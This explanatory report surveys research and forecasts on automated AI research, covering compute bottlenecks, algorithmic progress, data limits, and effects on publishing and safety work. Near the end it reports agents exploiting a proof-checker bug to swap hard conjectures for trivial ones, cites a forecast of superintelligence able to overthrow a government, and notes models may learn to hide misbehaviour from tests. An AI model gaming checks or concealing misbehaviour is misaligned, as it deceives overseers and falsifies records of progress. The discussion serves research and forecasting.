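Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes. The estimate of σ was 2.58.

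A second version of the model counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models, because a result from a tiny model may not carry over to a big one. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that labour could not replace them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

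The two versions therefore give opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, software alone could produce an explosion. If it is below 1, the effect of adding AI researchers fades, and Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion would require improvements to get easier to find as algorithms advance, even without extra research effort. They consider this fairly implausible because it would mean that a fixed human staff could also set off an explosion.

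The data are too weak to settle the matter, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also insecure, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side, when they calculated compute prices differently.

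An experiment inside a company would be more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute teams get, then comparing their progress, perhaps with agents supplying the labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Can agents get by with fewer chips?

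One reply to the compute argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can discard bad ideas in advance, stop failing runs early and test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. In the second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu represent the gain from small-scale tests by a factor *x*. If a run a thousandth of the full size gives a reliable answer, *x* is 1,000, because a company can do a thousand times as many tests.

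A large *x* helps, but if it stays constant, it does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, agents would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Otherwise, a growing workforce would use up the extra tests and the shortage would return.

Some evidence suggests that small runs can be a good guide to large ones. The optimizer Muon, which was discovered by people rather than agents, came from the nanoGPT speedrun, whose models have about 124 million adjustable numbers. METR notes that developers later used it in frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2. Karpathy reported that about 20 changes an agent had found on a 12-layer model also improved a 24-layer one, but the jump to a commercial model is much larger. When Anthropic tried one of its agents' weak-to-strong methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was within the noise. Stronger models showed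 better judgment in Prime Intellect's speedruns, which suggests that agents are learning to waste fewer runs, but nobody has shown that they extrapolate better than skilled people.

Agents can also free up chips. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. This is worth a lot of money at Google's size, but it is a tiny gain compared with a tenfold increase in researchers.

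In practice, the supply of compute is growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Growth like this could relieve the shortage for a while, but it is hard to speed up. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that accelerating chip production further would require dramatic economic changes. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

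### Improvements that need larger training runs

A fixed stock of chips would also limit the size of the final training run, and some of the best algorithms may be worth using only in large runs. One study estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that gain came from.

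Researchers took a small modern language model and replaced its components with older ones, such as an older optimizer or an older way of encoding word order. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than half. Compared with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, all the changes they tested together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, which overstates their combined effect. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

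Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the amount of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the LSTM by a wider margin as both received more compute. Extrapolating this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Another 3.7-fold gain came from Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of an estimated total gain of 3,360-fold.

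The same discoveries would have been worth far less if training runs had stayed small. They would also have been harder to recognise, because a method that works very well at large scale can look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test. Agents with a fixed stock of chips could therefore miss the most important ideas, or find them but be unable to benefit from them.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

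capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

Even a milder version of this limit could prevent an explosion from software alone. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, estimates that algorithms would have improved about half as fast with training compute held fixed. Halving the pace would also halve the return to research, *r*, lowering Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, below the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is otherwise optimistic about overcoming limits, but accepts that this one could very plausibly block a software explosion.

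Researchers might still find methods better suited to a fixed supply of chips, as Cunningham and colleagues argue. University groups, which have little compute, already do this to some extent. But there may not be enough such methods, and no leading company has had to depend on them.

Past progress may also understate how much algorithms can improve with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using, and that some future set could offer much more room for improvement than earlier ones. If so, an automated laboratory that started with far more chips than today's companies have could find many improvements without buying more.

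Gundlach's figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend becomes a large one at 2023 levels of compute. The study also covers only the period before reasoning models. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning used to train those models probably needs scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

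### Running out of easy improvements

Compute aside, agents may simply run out of improvements that they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person works slowly and can reach every apple. In their equation, λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, *x* is spending, *r* is the rate at which each dollar finds apples, and *A* and *H* stand for agents and humans:

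apples left = λ · e^(−*r*_H·*x*_H − *r*_A·*x*_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−*r*_H·*x*_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do:

| Budget | Share picked by agents alone | Share picked by people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
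| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

With these invented numbers, the expenditure horizon is about $5,000. Doubling the agents' budget beyond that point adds almost nothing, so two agents are not worth two people. The best split of $10,000 is about $1,800 for agents and the rest for people, who together pick 71%.

Under this model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, and then the pace returns to what people can manage. This forecast differs from those of models in which AI makes every researcher more productive. If new agents are released often, a series of such jumps could look like smooth growth.

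Cunningham and Shetty take much of their evidence from the nanoGPT speedrun, where METR has graded each of 77 records by how deep the idea was. The contest's history lists AI agents among the contributors to four of these records up to March 2026. Two of the four cut training time by about 1% each, compared with 21% for the Muon optimizer, and METR rated none of the four as deep. One agent did notice that the program was not applying one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

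METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from four records, because recent human contributions look much the same. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts came before the successful ones or how closely people directed the agents.

Shallow ideas can also add up to a large gain. By METR's grading, shallow and moderate ideas account for about a 21-fold speed-up in the contest, and deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. An agent that never had a deep idea might therefore have achieved most of the speed-up. But contestants took many of the useful ideas from papers and software that other people had written, and agents can borrow only what someone has already invented. Prime Intellect's agents also depended on human records.

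The level at which agents plateau is uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate agents' contribution to an optimization problem as equal to about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, both for March 2026. Later models have done better on the speedruns, so that level is rising.

Cunningham and Shetty also let the robot grow taller by eating the apples. Progress sustains itself if each generation's discoveries put enough new improvements within reach of the next, which in the equations depends on how densely the apples grow just above the current reach. A thick cluster would let the agents keep improving, while a gap would leave them waiting for people to make the next deep discovery. Nobody knows which pattern AI research problems follow. Cunningham and Shetty guess that prompts and scaffolds offer many easy improvements, and that the first stage of training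 offers fewer because testing whether a change works at scale takes so long.

### Why progress may come in spurts

Even an agent with unlimited ability could produce only a brief period of rapid progress if it worked on just one part of the system. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that each cost $50 million in compute, and agents can improve only the second. Making that part ten times as efficient would lower the total from $100 million to $55 million, a 1.8-fold improvement. Making it free would save only another $5 million.

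The feedback weakens as the second part improves. At first, that part accounts for half of the cost, so a 1% improvement in it makes the whole process about 0.5% more efficient. After the tenfold gain, it accounts for only 9%, so another 1% improvement makes the process about 0.09% more efficient. Total feedback could start above 1 and then fall below it, even with agents as skilled as before. This would produce one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

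Progress could speed up again after a spurt if agents also learned to improve the first part. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in running models more efficiently, and least in designing new architectures. A sharp fall in the price of using a model would therefore be weak evidence that more capable models would soon arrive just as quickly.

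### Running short of data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement left after accounting for compute, so a company that filters its text more carefully appears to have found a better algorithm. Epoch AI has also suggested that better data could explain most of the measured gains.

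In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment that separates the effect of newer training data from that of newer training recipes. The experimenters took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

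The difference may be smaller at the frontier. Bad text does less harm to a large model than to a small one, because the large model has more capacity. Many changes to training recipes were also meant to make very large runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models would not show. Millidge accepts that genuine algorithmic advances, including reinforcement learning and Muon, have begun to contribute more.

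If data drove much of the past progress, forecasts that extend the trend may be too optimistic. The stock of text is limited, and once a company has filtered out the worst of it, further filtering helps less. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but this also becomes harder once AI passes the experts' level, which Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling".

Agents might get past this limit by building training environments, sets of tasks with automatic checks that a model can practise on. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so a model can learn to do things that nobody could have demonstrated. Agents could also think about a problem for a long time and train their successors on the best answers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, adds that automated researchers could test changes to data by trial and error, as they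 do with code. People already build environments that take models beyond the human level in some subjects, but there is little evidence yet of agents doing this without people, particularly for work with no automatic score.

New methods would also be harder for later models to learn. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. If an agent invented a replacement, later models would start with only a handful of papers about it. Current models need far more examples than people do to learn something well, so agents would have to write many varied examples themselves or find a way of learning from fewer.

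Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. For example, if three steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a multiplier of 1.5 might lengthen them to 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. This conclusion depends on the multiplier staying constant. If it doubled at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant multiplier but has no measurements of it.

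A lack of data could also delay the start of the loop. Forethought thinks this is plausible because there is plenty of data on code but very little that shows research taste. Finished papers leave out most of the decisions behind them, including which ideas the researchers dropped. To teach models to make such decisions, companies may have to record researchers at work or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

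## Whether and when superintelligence would follow

Even if agents overcame all of these limits, they would improve fastest at AI research. The last step in the argument for superintelligence is that they would then become better at everything else too.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability (skill at improving algorithms) from broad capability (skill at the work that matters to the rest of the economy). Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. Each generation of AI could therefore be much better than the last at speeding up training but no better at treating patients.

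Their equations show when this would happen. Total feedback, *F*, now depends only on narrow capability, and algorithms improve at an accelerating rate if it is above 1. For broad capability, let *e* be the percentage increase that follows from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, and let *s* be the percentage change in *e* itself over the same 1% rise. Broad capability accelerates only if

*F* + *s* > 1

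If *e* stays constant, *s* is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. But if *F* is 1.2 and *s* is −0.3, then after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as at the start, while broad capability grows at 63% of its original rate.

A shortage of data could make *s* negative. An agent can test which optimizer is faster and get a result within minutes. Evidence on whether a treatment worked or a treaty held takes years to arrive, and a better algorithm does not make it arrive sooner. Because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization tasks, Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary scaling will take AI past people at optimizing algorithms but not at other practical work.

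The boundary is not sharp. An acceleration would probably include most things a program can check, such as software, games and much of mathematics. It might also produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progressed slowly. Such a gap already exists. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot do a video editor's job.

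### How narrow progress could spread

An agent built only to raise a benchmark score might still find a method that helps with everything. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm (one that needs few examples), which could keep updating a model while people use it. Today's models need many examples, which limits them most where examples are scarce. A sample-efficient model could learn from ten negotiations, as a trainee diplomat does, rather than from records of ten thousand.

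Patel thinks such spillovers are normal. Researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields. On this view, AI that is unusually good at machine-learning research could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting AI would be more capable in all areas.

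One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that this skips the hardest part, which is turning a vague goal such as "general intelligence" into a measure that agents cannot game. Someone has to do this before an agent can raise a score. In reply, Patel suggested measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel also argued that public collections of training text improved mainly through better filtering and better AI-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without being experts in anything else.

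This reply works better for the first stage of training than for the later ones, where companies still pay doctors, lawyers and other experts to demonstrate their work. Patel's examples are also successes picked with hindsight. Many methods generalize less well, including those that Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents found. But the newest models have become better at learning from a little practice, as Epoch AI's board-game tests showed. If agents could improve this ability further on their own, narrow progress would be much more likely to become broad.

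### Other routes to superintelligence

Automated research may not be necessary. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

| Route | What would take AI past the human level | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | More compute, larger models and more data | How much capability each increase in scale adds |
| New paradigms | A different design or way of learning | Breakthroughs are almost impossible to predict |
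| Collectives | Many human-level agents working as a company or a market | How large groups of agents behave |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems that help to build better ones | Whether the gains explode, fizzle out or do something in between |

The case for scaling rests on three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies invest about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten more years of this would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold. For each AI system running today, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people on Earth.

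Research still matters on this route, because a factor of 3 comes from better algorithms. Without it, the increase over ten years would be about 550,000-fold. That is still large, but more compute does not automatically mean more intelligence. Even chess programs search only a tiny fraction of the possible moves and depend on good rules of thumb to choose which ones. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that individual models will need new ideas as well as more compute.

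Even if single models stopped improving at the human level, companies could run millions of them, and together they might surpass that level, much as a research institute achieves more than any of its members. AI managers could, in principle, talk to every worker directly, so they would need fewer layers of bureaucracy. But human organizations also depend on people knowing different things. Today's specialized agents are often the same model with different instructions, and nobody knows how much near-identical agents can gain from working together.

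Even recursive improvement does not always need an automated AI researcher. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three types by analogy with human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the code and hardware designs, which is the job of an automated AI researcher. "Memetic" improvement comes from what AI systems produce, such as proofs, software tools and records of solved problems, which later systems can use or learn from. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games, improved this way while its design stayed the same. "Cooperative" improvement happens when a group saves resources by specializing and uses them to specialize further.

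Progress on one route can also lead to progress on the others. A more efficient algorithm lets a company run a larger collective, the collective can search for a new paradigm, and the new paradigm may make better use of the next generation of chips. Automated research would speed up each of these steps. Superintelligence is possible without it, but would probably take longer, since people would have to find the remaining ideas at a human pace.

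### Frictions along the way

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles, each with something that might relieve it:

| Obstacle | Possible relief |
| --- | --- |
| Good training data run short | Simulations, AI-generated data, methods that need fewer examples |
| Costs and demand for resources grow too fast | Revenue from AI, more efficient models |
| Today's neural networks are the wrong approach | New methods, perhaps with help from AI |
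| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers |
| AI cannot form new concepts | Learning from direct contact with the world, or large collectives |
| Nobody can score general superhuman ability | Automated tests, AI help for human judges |
| Society deliberately slows AI down | Economic and military competition |

Some argue that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from better algorithms, and that progress is what is in doubt, but without it the wait would still be only a little over two years. However, the argument leaves out experiments.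 The extra researchers would need to run more of them, and the supply of chips for that may not grow as fast.

The "abstraction barrier" is more speculative. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suggests that AI trained on human writing may only be able to recombine concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science, could work its way to general relativity. Patel proposes nearly the same experiment, with a cut-off of 1700, as a way to measure progress. It would be hard to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1700 than modern models need.

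The difficulty of scoring superhuman ability has already caused trouble on a small scale. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. A self-improvement loop that relied on this checker would have recorded excellent progress even though the agents were not getting better at mathematics.

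### Would automated research be enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have proposed that AI may be a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' summary, this means AI's effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that rapid progress on tasks whose results a program can check will lead to broad self-improvement.

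Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) reports one of Narayanan's reasons, that AI needs real-world data. A model can reason flawlessly and still get nowhere if its assumptions are wrong. Tom Davidson of Forethought answered that AI research is a special case because AI companies both build the models and produce the relevant data, mainly examples of how people do AI research.

Davidson's answer makes it more plausible that the loop could run, but it does not address the objection that the loop might improve models only in some fields. A company with plenty of data about AI research may still have little about running a hospital, so its models could improve quickly at the first and slowly at the second. To overcome this limit, the agents would also have to find ways of learning from less data, or the company would have to collect much more data by putting its models to work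 in other fields.

AI could also become superintelligent and still change the world slowly. More compute does not speed up a chemical reaction or shorten the time a patient takes to recover, and an AI system with an excellent theory of a disease would still have to test the theory. The view that AI's effects will be gradual therefore does not imply that its abilities will stay near the human level.

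Another objection, for which Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, is that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. They accept this, but reply that nobody knows where the curve for AI research would flatten. AI research would still lead to superintelligence if the curve levelled off far above the best human organizations, but might not if it levelled off after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

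Early data will not settle this easily, because differences in growth that are small at first can compound into large ones. If AI raised research output by 60% a year while the difficulty of research rose by 50%, yearly progress would nearly double over a decade. If those two figures were swapped, it would fall by nearly half. But in the first year, the change would be only about 6% or 7% either way, far smaller than the uncertainty in current estimates.

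### The forecasts and their grounds

Forecasts from before 2026 are now mainly of historical interest. According to Transformer, nearly 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 collectively gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds that AI could download and fine-tune an open language model on its own by 2028, but agents were already doing much the same in PostTrainBench by early 2026.

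In August 2025, METR asked a panel that included experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, fitting three years' growth into one. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 8%.

Several well-known forecasters have since come to expect faster progress. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Patel explained one change of mind in an essay that month, and two weeks later published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*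 (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a forecast that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave on the same podcast.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack Clark | May | A frontier model can train its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028; 30% for 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
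| Paul Christiano | November | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows AI down |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November | Full automation | Median date of 2040 |

Clark took public benchmarks as evidence that AI could already automate most, and perhaps all, of AI engineering. Most progress in the field comes from that kind of work, so even uncreative systems might improve themselves, though more slowly. Clark did not expect a model that could train its successor any sooner because AI had not yet shown much creativity. In 2016, AlphaGo surprised experts with a brilliant move in its match against Lee Sedol, and Clark thought it a mildly bad sign that no more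 impressive example had replaced it in ten years. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that today's methods have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term" and argued that training AI on tasks with checkable outcomes would be a dead end if AI were really close to learning as people do. In early 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

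Patel cites new evidence from inside Anthropic. After three months inside the company, METR concluded that it was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. METR's finding is stronger evidence than the staff surveys because it comes from an outside evaluator and concerns the pace of progress. But it covers only well-scoped tasks, and one doubling does not show that the pace will double again.

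Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. As it does, Kokotajlo expects narrow capabilities to spill over quickly into broad ones, so that weaknesses such as needing too much data "melt away".

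Erdil's views have also changed considerably. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague expected human-level AI to take another three decades. In Transformer's article, Erdil said that AI was still "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering by itself, which agents now do routinely.

### How much the forecasters disagree

Some of these forecasts are closer than they look because they concern different events. Clark's 60% is for a model that can build its successor, even if the successor is only slightly better. Erdil's 20% requires automation, acceleration and broad ability, all before 2029. Someone who accepted Clark's 60% and gave automation a one-in-three chance of leading to such an explosion by then would also arrive at 20%. Erdil's two forecasts are also compatible, since a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years still allows for a slower path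 to 2040.

Small differences in how a milestone is worded can affect a forecast as much as differences in evidence. After OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that the announcement met its own definition of the milestone, largely because that definition required the system to be "autonomous". In October it also gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing its threshold for automated machine-learning research by the end of 2027. This is close to Clark's 30% for 2027, but FutureSearch's forecast covers only one company and requires that company to report crossing the threshold.

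Even with identical definitions, Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates would differ by more than 30 percentage points. They do not consider this a huge difference, and they agree that either estimate is high enough to require a serious plan.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel expects models to make similar progress in AI research.

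Toby Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics. He writes that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also notes that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results.

Patel accepts Ord's description but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and a list of proved conjectures is useful mainly for the theories it inspires. AI companies want whatever trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Patel also cites a conversation with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because important pieces were already known. Agents that keep combining known ideas might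 therefore find an advance as important as the transformer without a profound new theory.

But a failed idea costs much more in AI research than in mathematics. Clark describes a project in which mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 open problems. It produced 13 solutions, only one of which they considered mildly interesting. Newer models do far better, but even that success rate was worthwhile because a failed proof attempt costs little. If each attempt had been a training run costing $1 million, the project would have cost about $700 million. Agents can screen ideas with smaller runs, but then they have to judge which results will hold at full size, which checking a proof doesn't require.

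Agents have done worse in tests on AI research than in mathematics. In Epoch AI's search for a new training method, agents had a clear score to improve but still fell far short of the method humans had discovered. That was a single problem, and stronger models have come out since. A new test of the same kind would be a better check on Patel's analogy than having agents prove another theorem.

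## What automated AI research would change

Automated research can have some effects without superintelligence, or even agents that can choose their own questions. Agents already produce some kinds of work faster than people can check it, so companies, conferences and publishers have changed their rules. Other effects, such as flaws that pass from one generation of AI to the next, are still mostly predictions.

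### From doing research to checking it

People at Anthropic now do less of the work at each step of AI development. Engineers who used to write code now mostly direct and review it, and researchers increasingly have to decide which experiments are worth running. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, where even the engineer doesn't know what a good answer would be, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

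Some employees have mixed feelings about the change. One misses the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help with a script, and sees each request that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Anthropic chose these quotations, so they may not be typical, but the second illustrates a problem that Chan and colleagues predict more generally. Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to find errors, just as checking becomes their main job.

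Agents also make some kinds of checking easier. They leave far more complete records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. Agents free up researchers' time too, which a company could use for oversight. But it could also use that time to make its models more capable, which would leave more to oversee.

### More papers than reviewers can read

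The amount of work that needs checking is also growing quickly outside AI companies. GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is built, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Researchers post papers on the website arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen them. Monthly submissions doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

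In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) attributes the increase partly to AI tools. Before AI, the time needed to write a paper kept most people's output low, and moderators had to restrain only a few people. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers a month. Boboris calls this limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

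Submissions rose despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October. At two papers each, that would take at least 21,000 people, so a few very prolific authors cannot account for the total. It might have been higher without the limit.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time human moderators have rather than how much science people do. That describes the policy fairly, and the policy penalizes people who use AI to do good work quickly. But removing the limit would put more papers online without giving anyone more time to read them.

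The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has to choose the best papers from a growing number of submissions. It received about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC lists 1,665. If each paper needs three readers, each of the 99 committee members would have about 50 papers to read, compared with about 24 for 800 papers, though outside reviewers will do some of this reading. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, have grown even faster, from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027.

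STOC's committee adopted five rules as an experiment:

| Rule | Main reasons |
| --- | --- |
| At most five submissions per author | Leaves time for proper discussion of each paper |
| Authors give their names | They have to stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid |
| All submissions are public | Discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality |
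| An author explains the paper in a video | Gives evidence that the authors understand it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose it | AI can help with research, writing and checking |

The video rule is the most unusual. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely for a poor talk, so a correct proof of an important result could be rejected because its author cannot explain it. The committee adopted the rule because AI tools now let people make progress on major open problems without understanding them.

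Proof checkers such as Lean can verify results in mathematics, so the scarce resource there is increasingly people who can judge whether a result matters and explain it to others. AI research has no equivalent tool for most of its results. A reviewer who doubts an experiment may have to repeat it, which takes computing power as well as time, so a large volume of agent-written research would be harder to handle in AI than in mathematics.

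### The plan to automate safety research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and keep to human values in new situations. In 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a vast amount of compute. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed the team's co-leader about the plan and its four-year deadline.

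The idea is still central to OpenAI's strategy. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says the company wants to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. One reason is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

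Automation could help safety research keep up with other AI research because the safety workforce would grow along with the rest of the company's. If a company keeps a fifth of its agents on alignment, doubling the number of agents doubles the work on alignment. A company could not hire and train human safety researchers that quickly. Safety research and other AI research have also helped each other. The main method for training early AI assistants, which uses people's ratings of their answers, came out of alignment work.

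There is some early evidence that agents can do alignment research. They beat two human researchers in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, although their method did not produce a clear gain when the company tried it on a production model. The problem in the study also had a numerical score, which much of alignment research lacks.

According to Pachocki, current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Chan and colleagues expect this to put safety at a disadvantage. If a model hides its misbehaviour well enough, it gets the same test result as a model that behaves well, so an agent trying to improve that result might only teach the model to hide its misbehaviour better.

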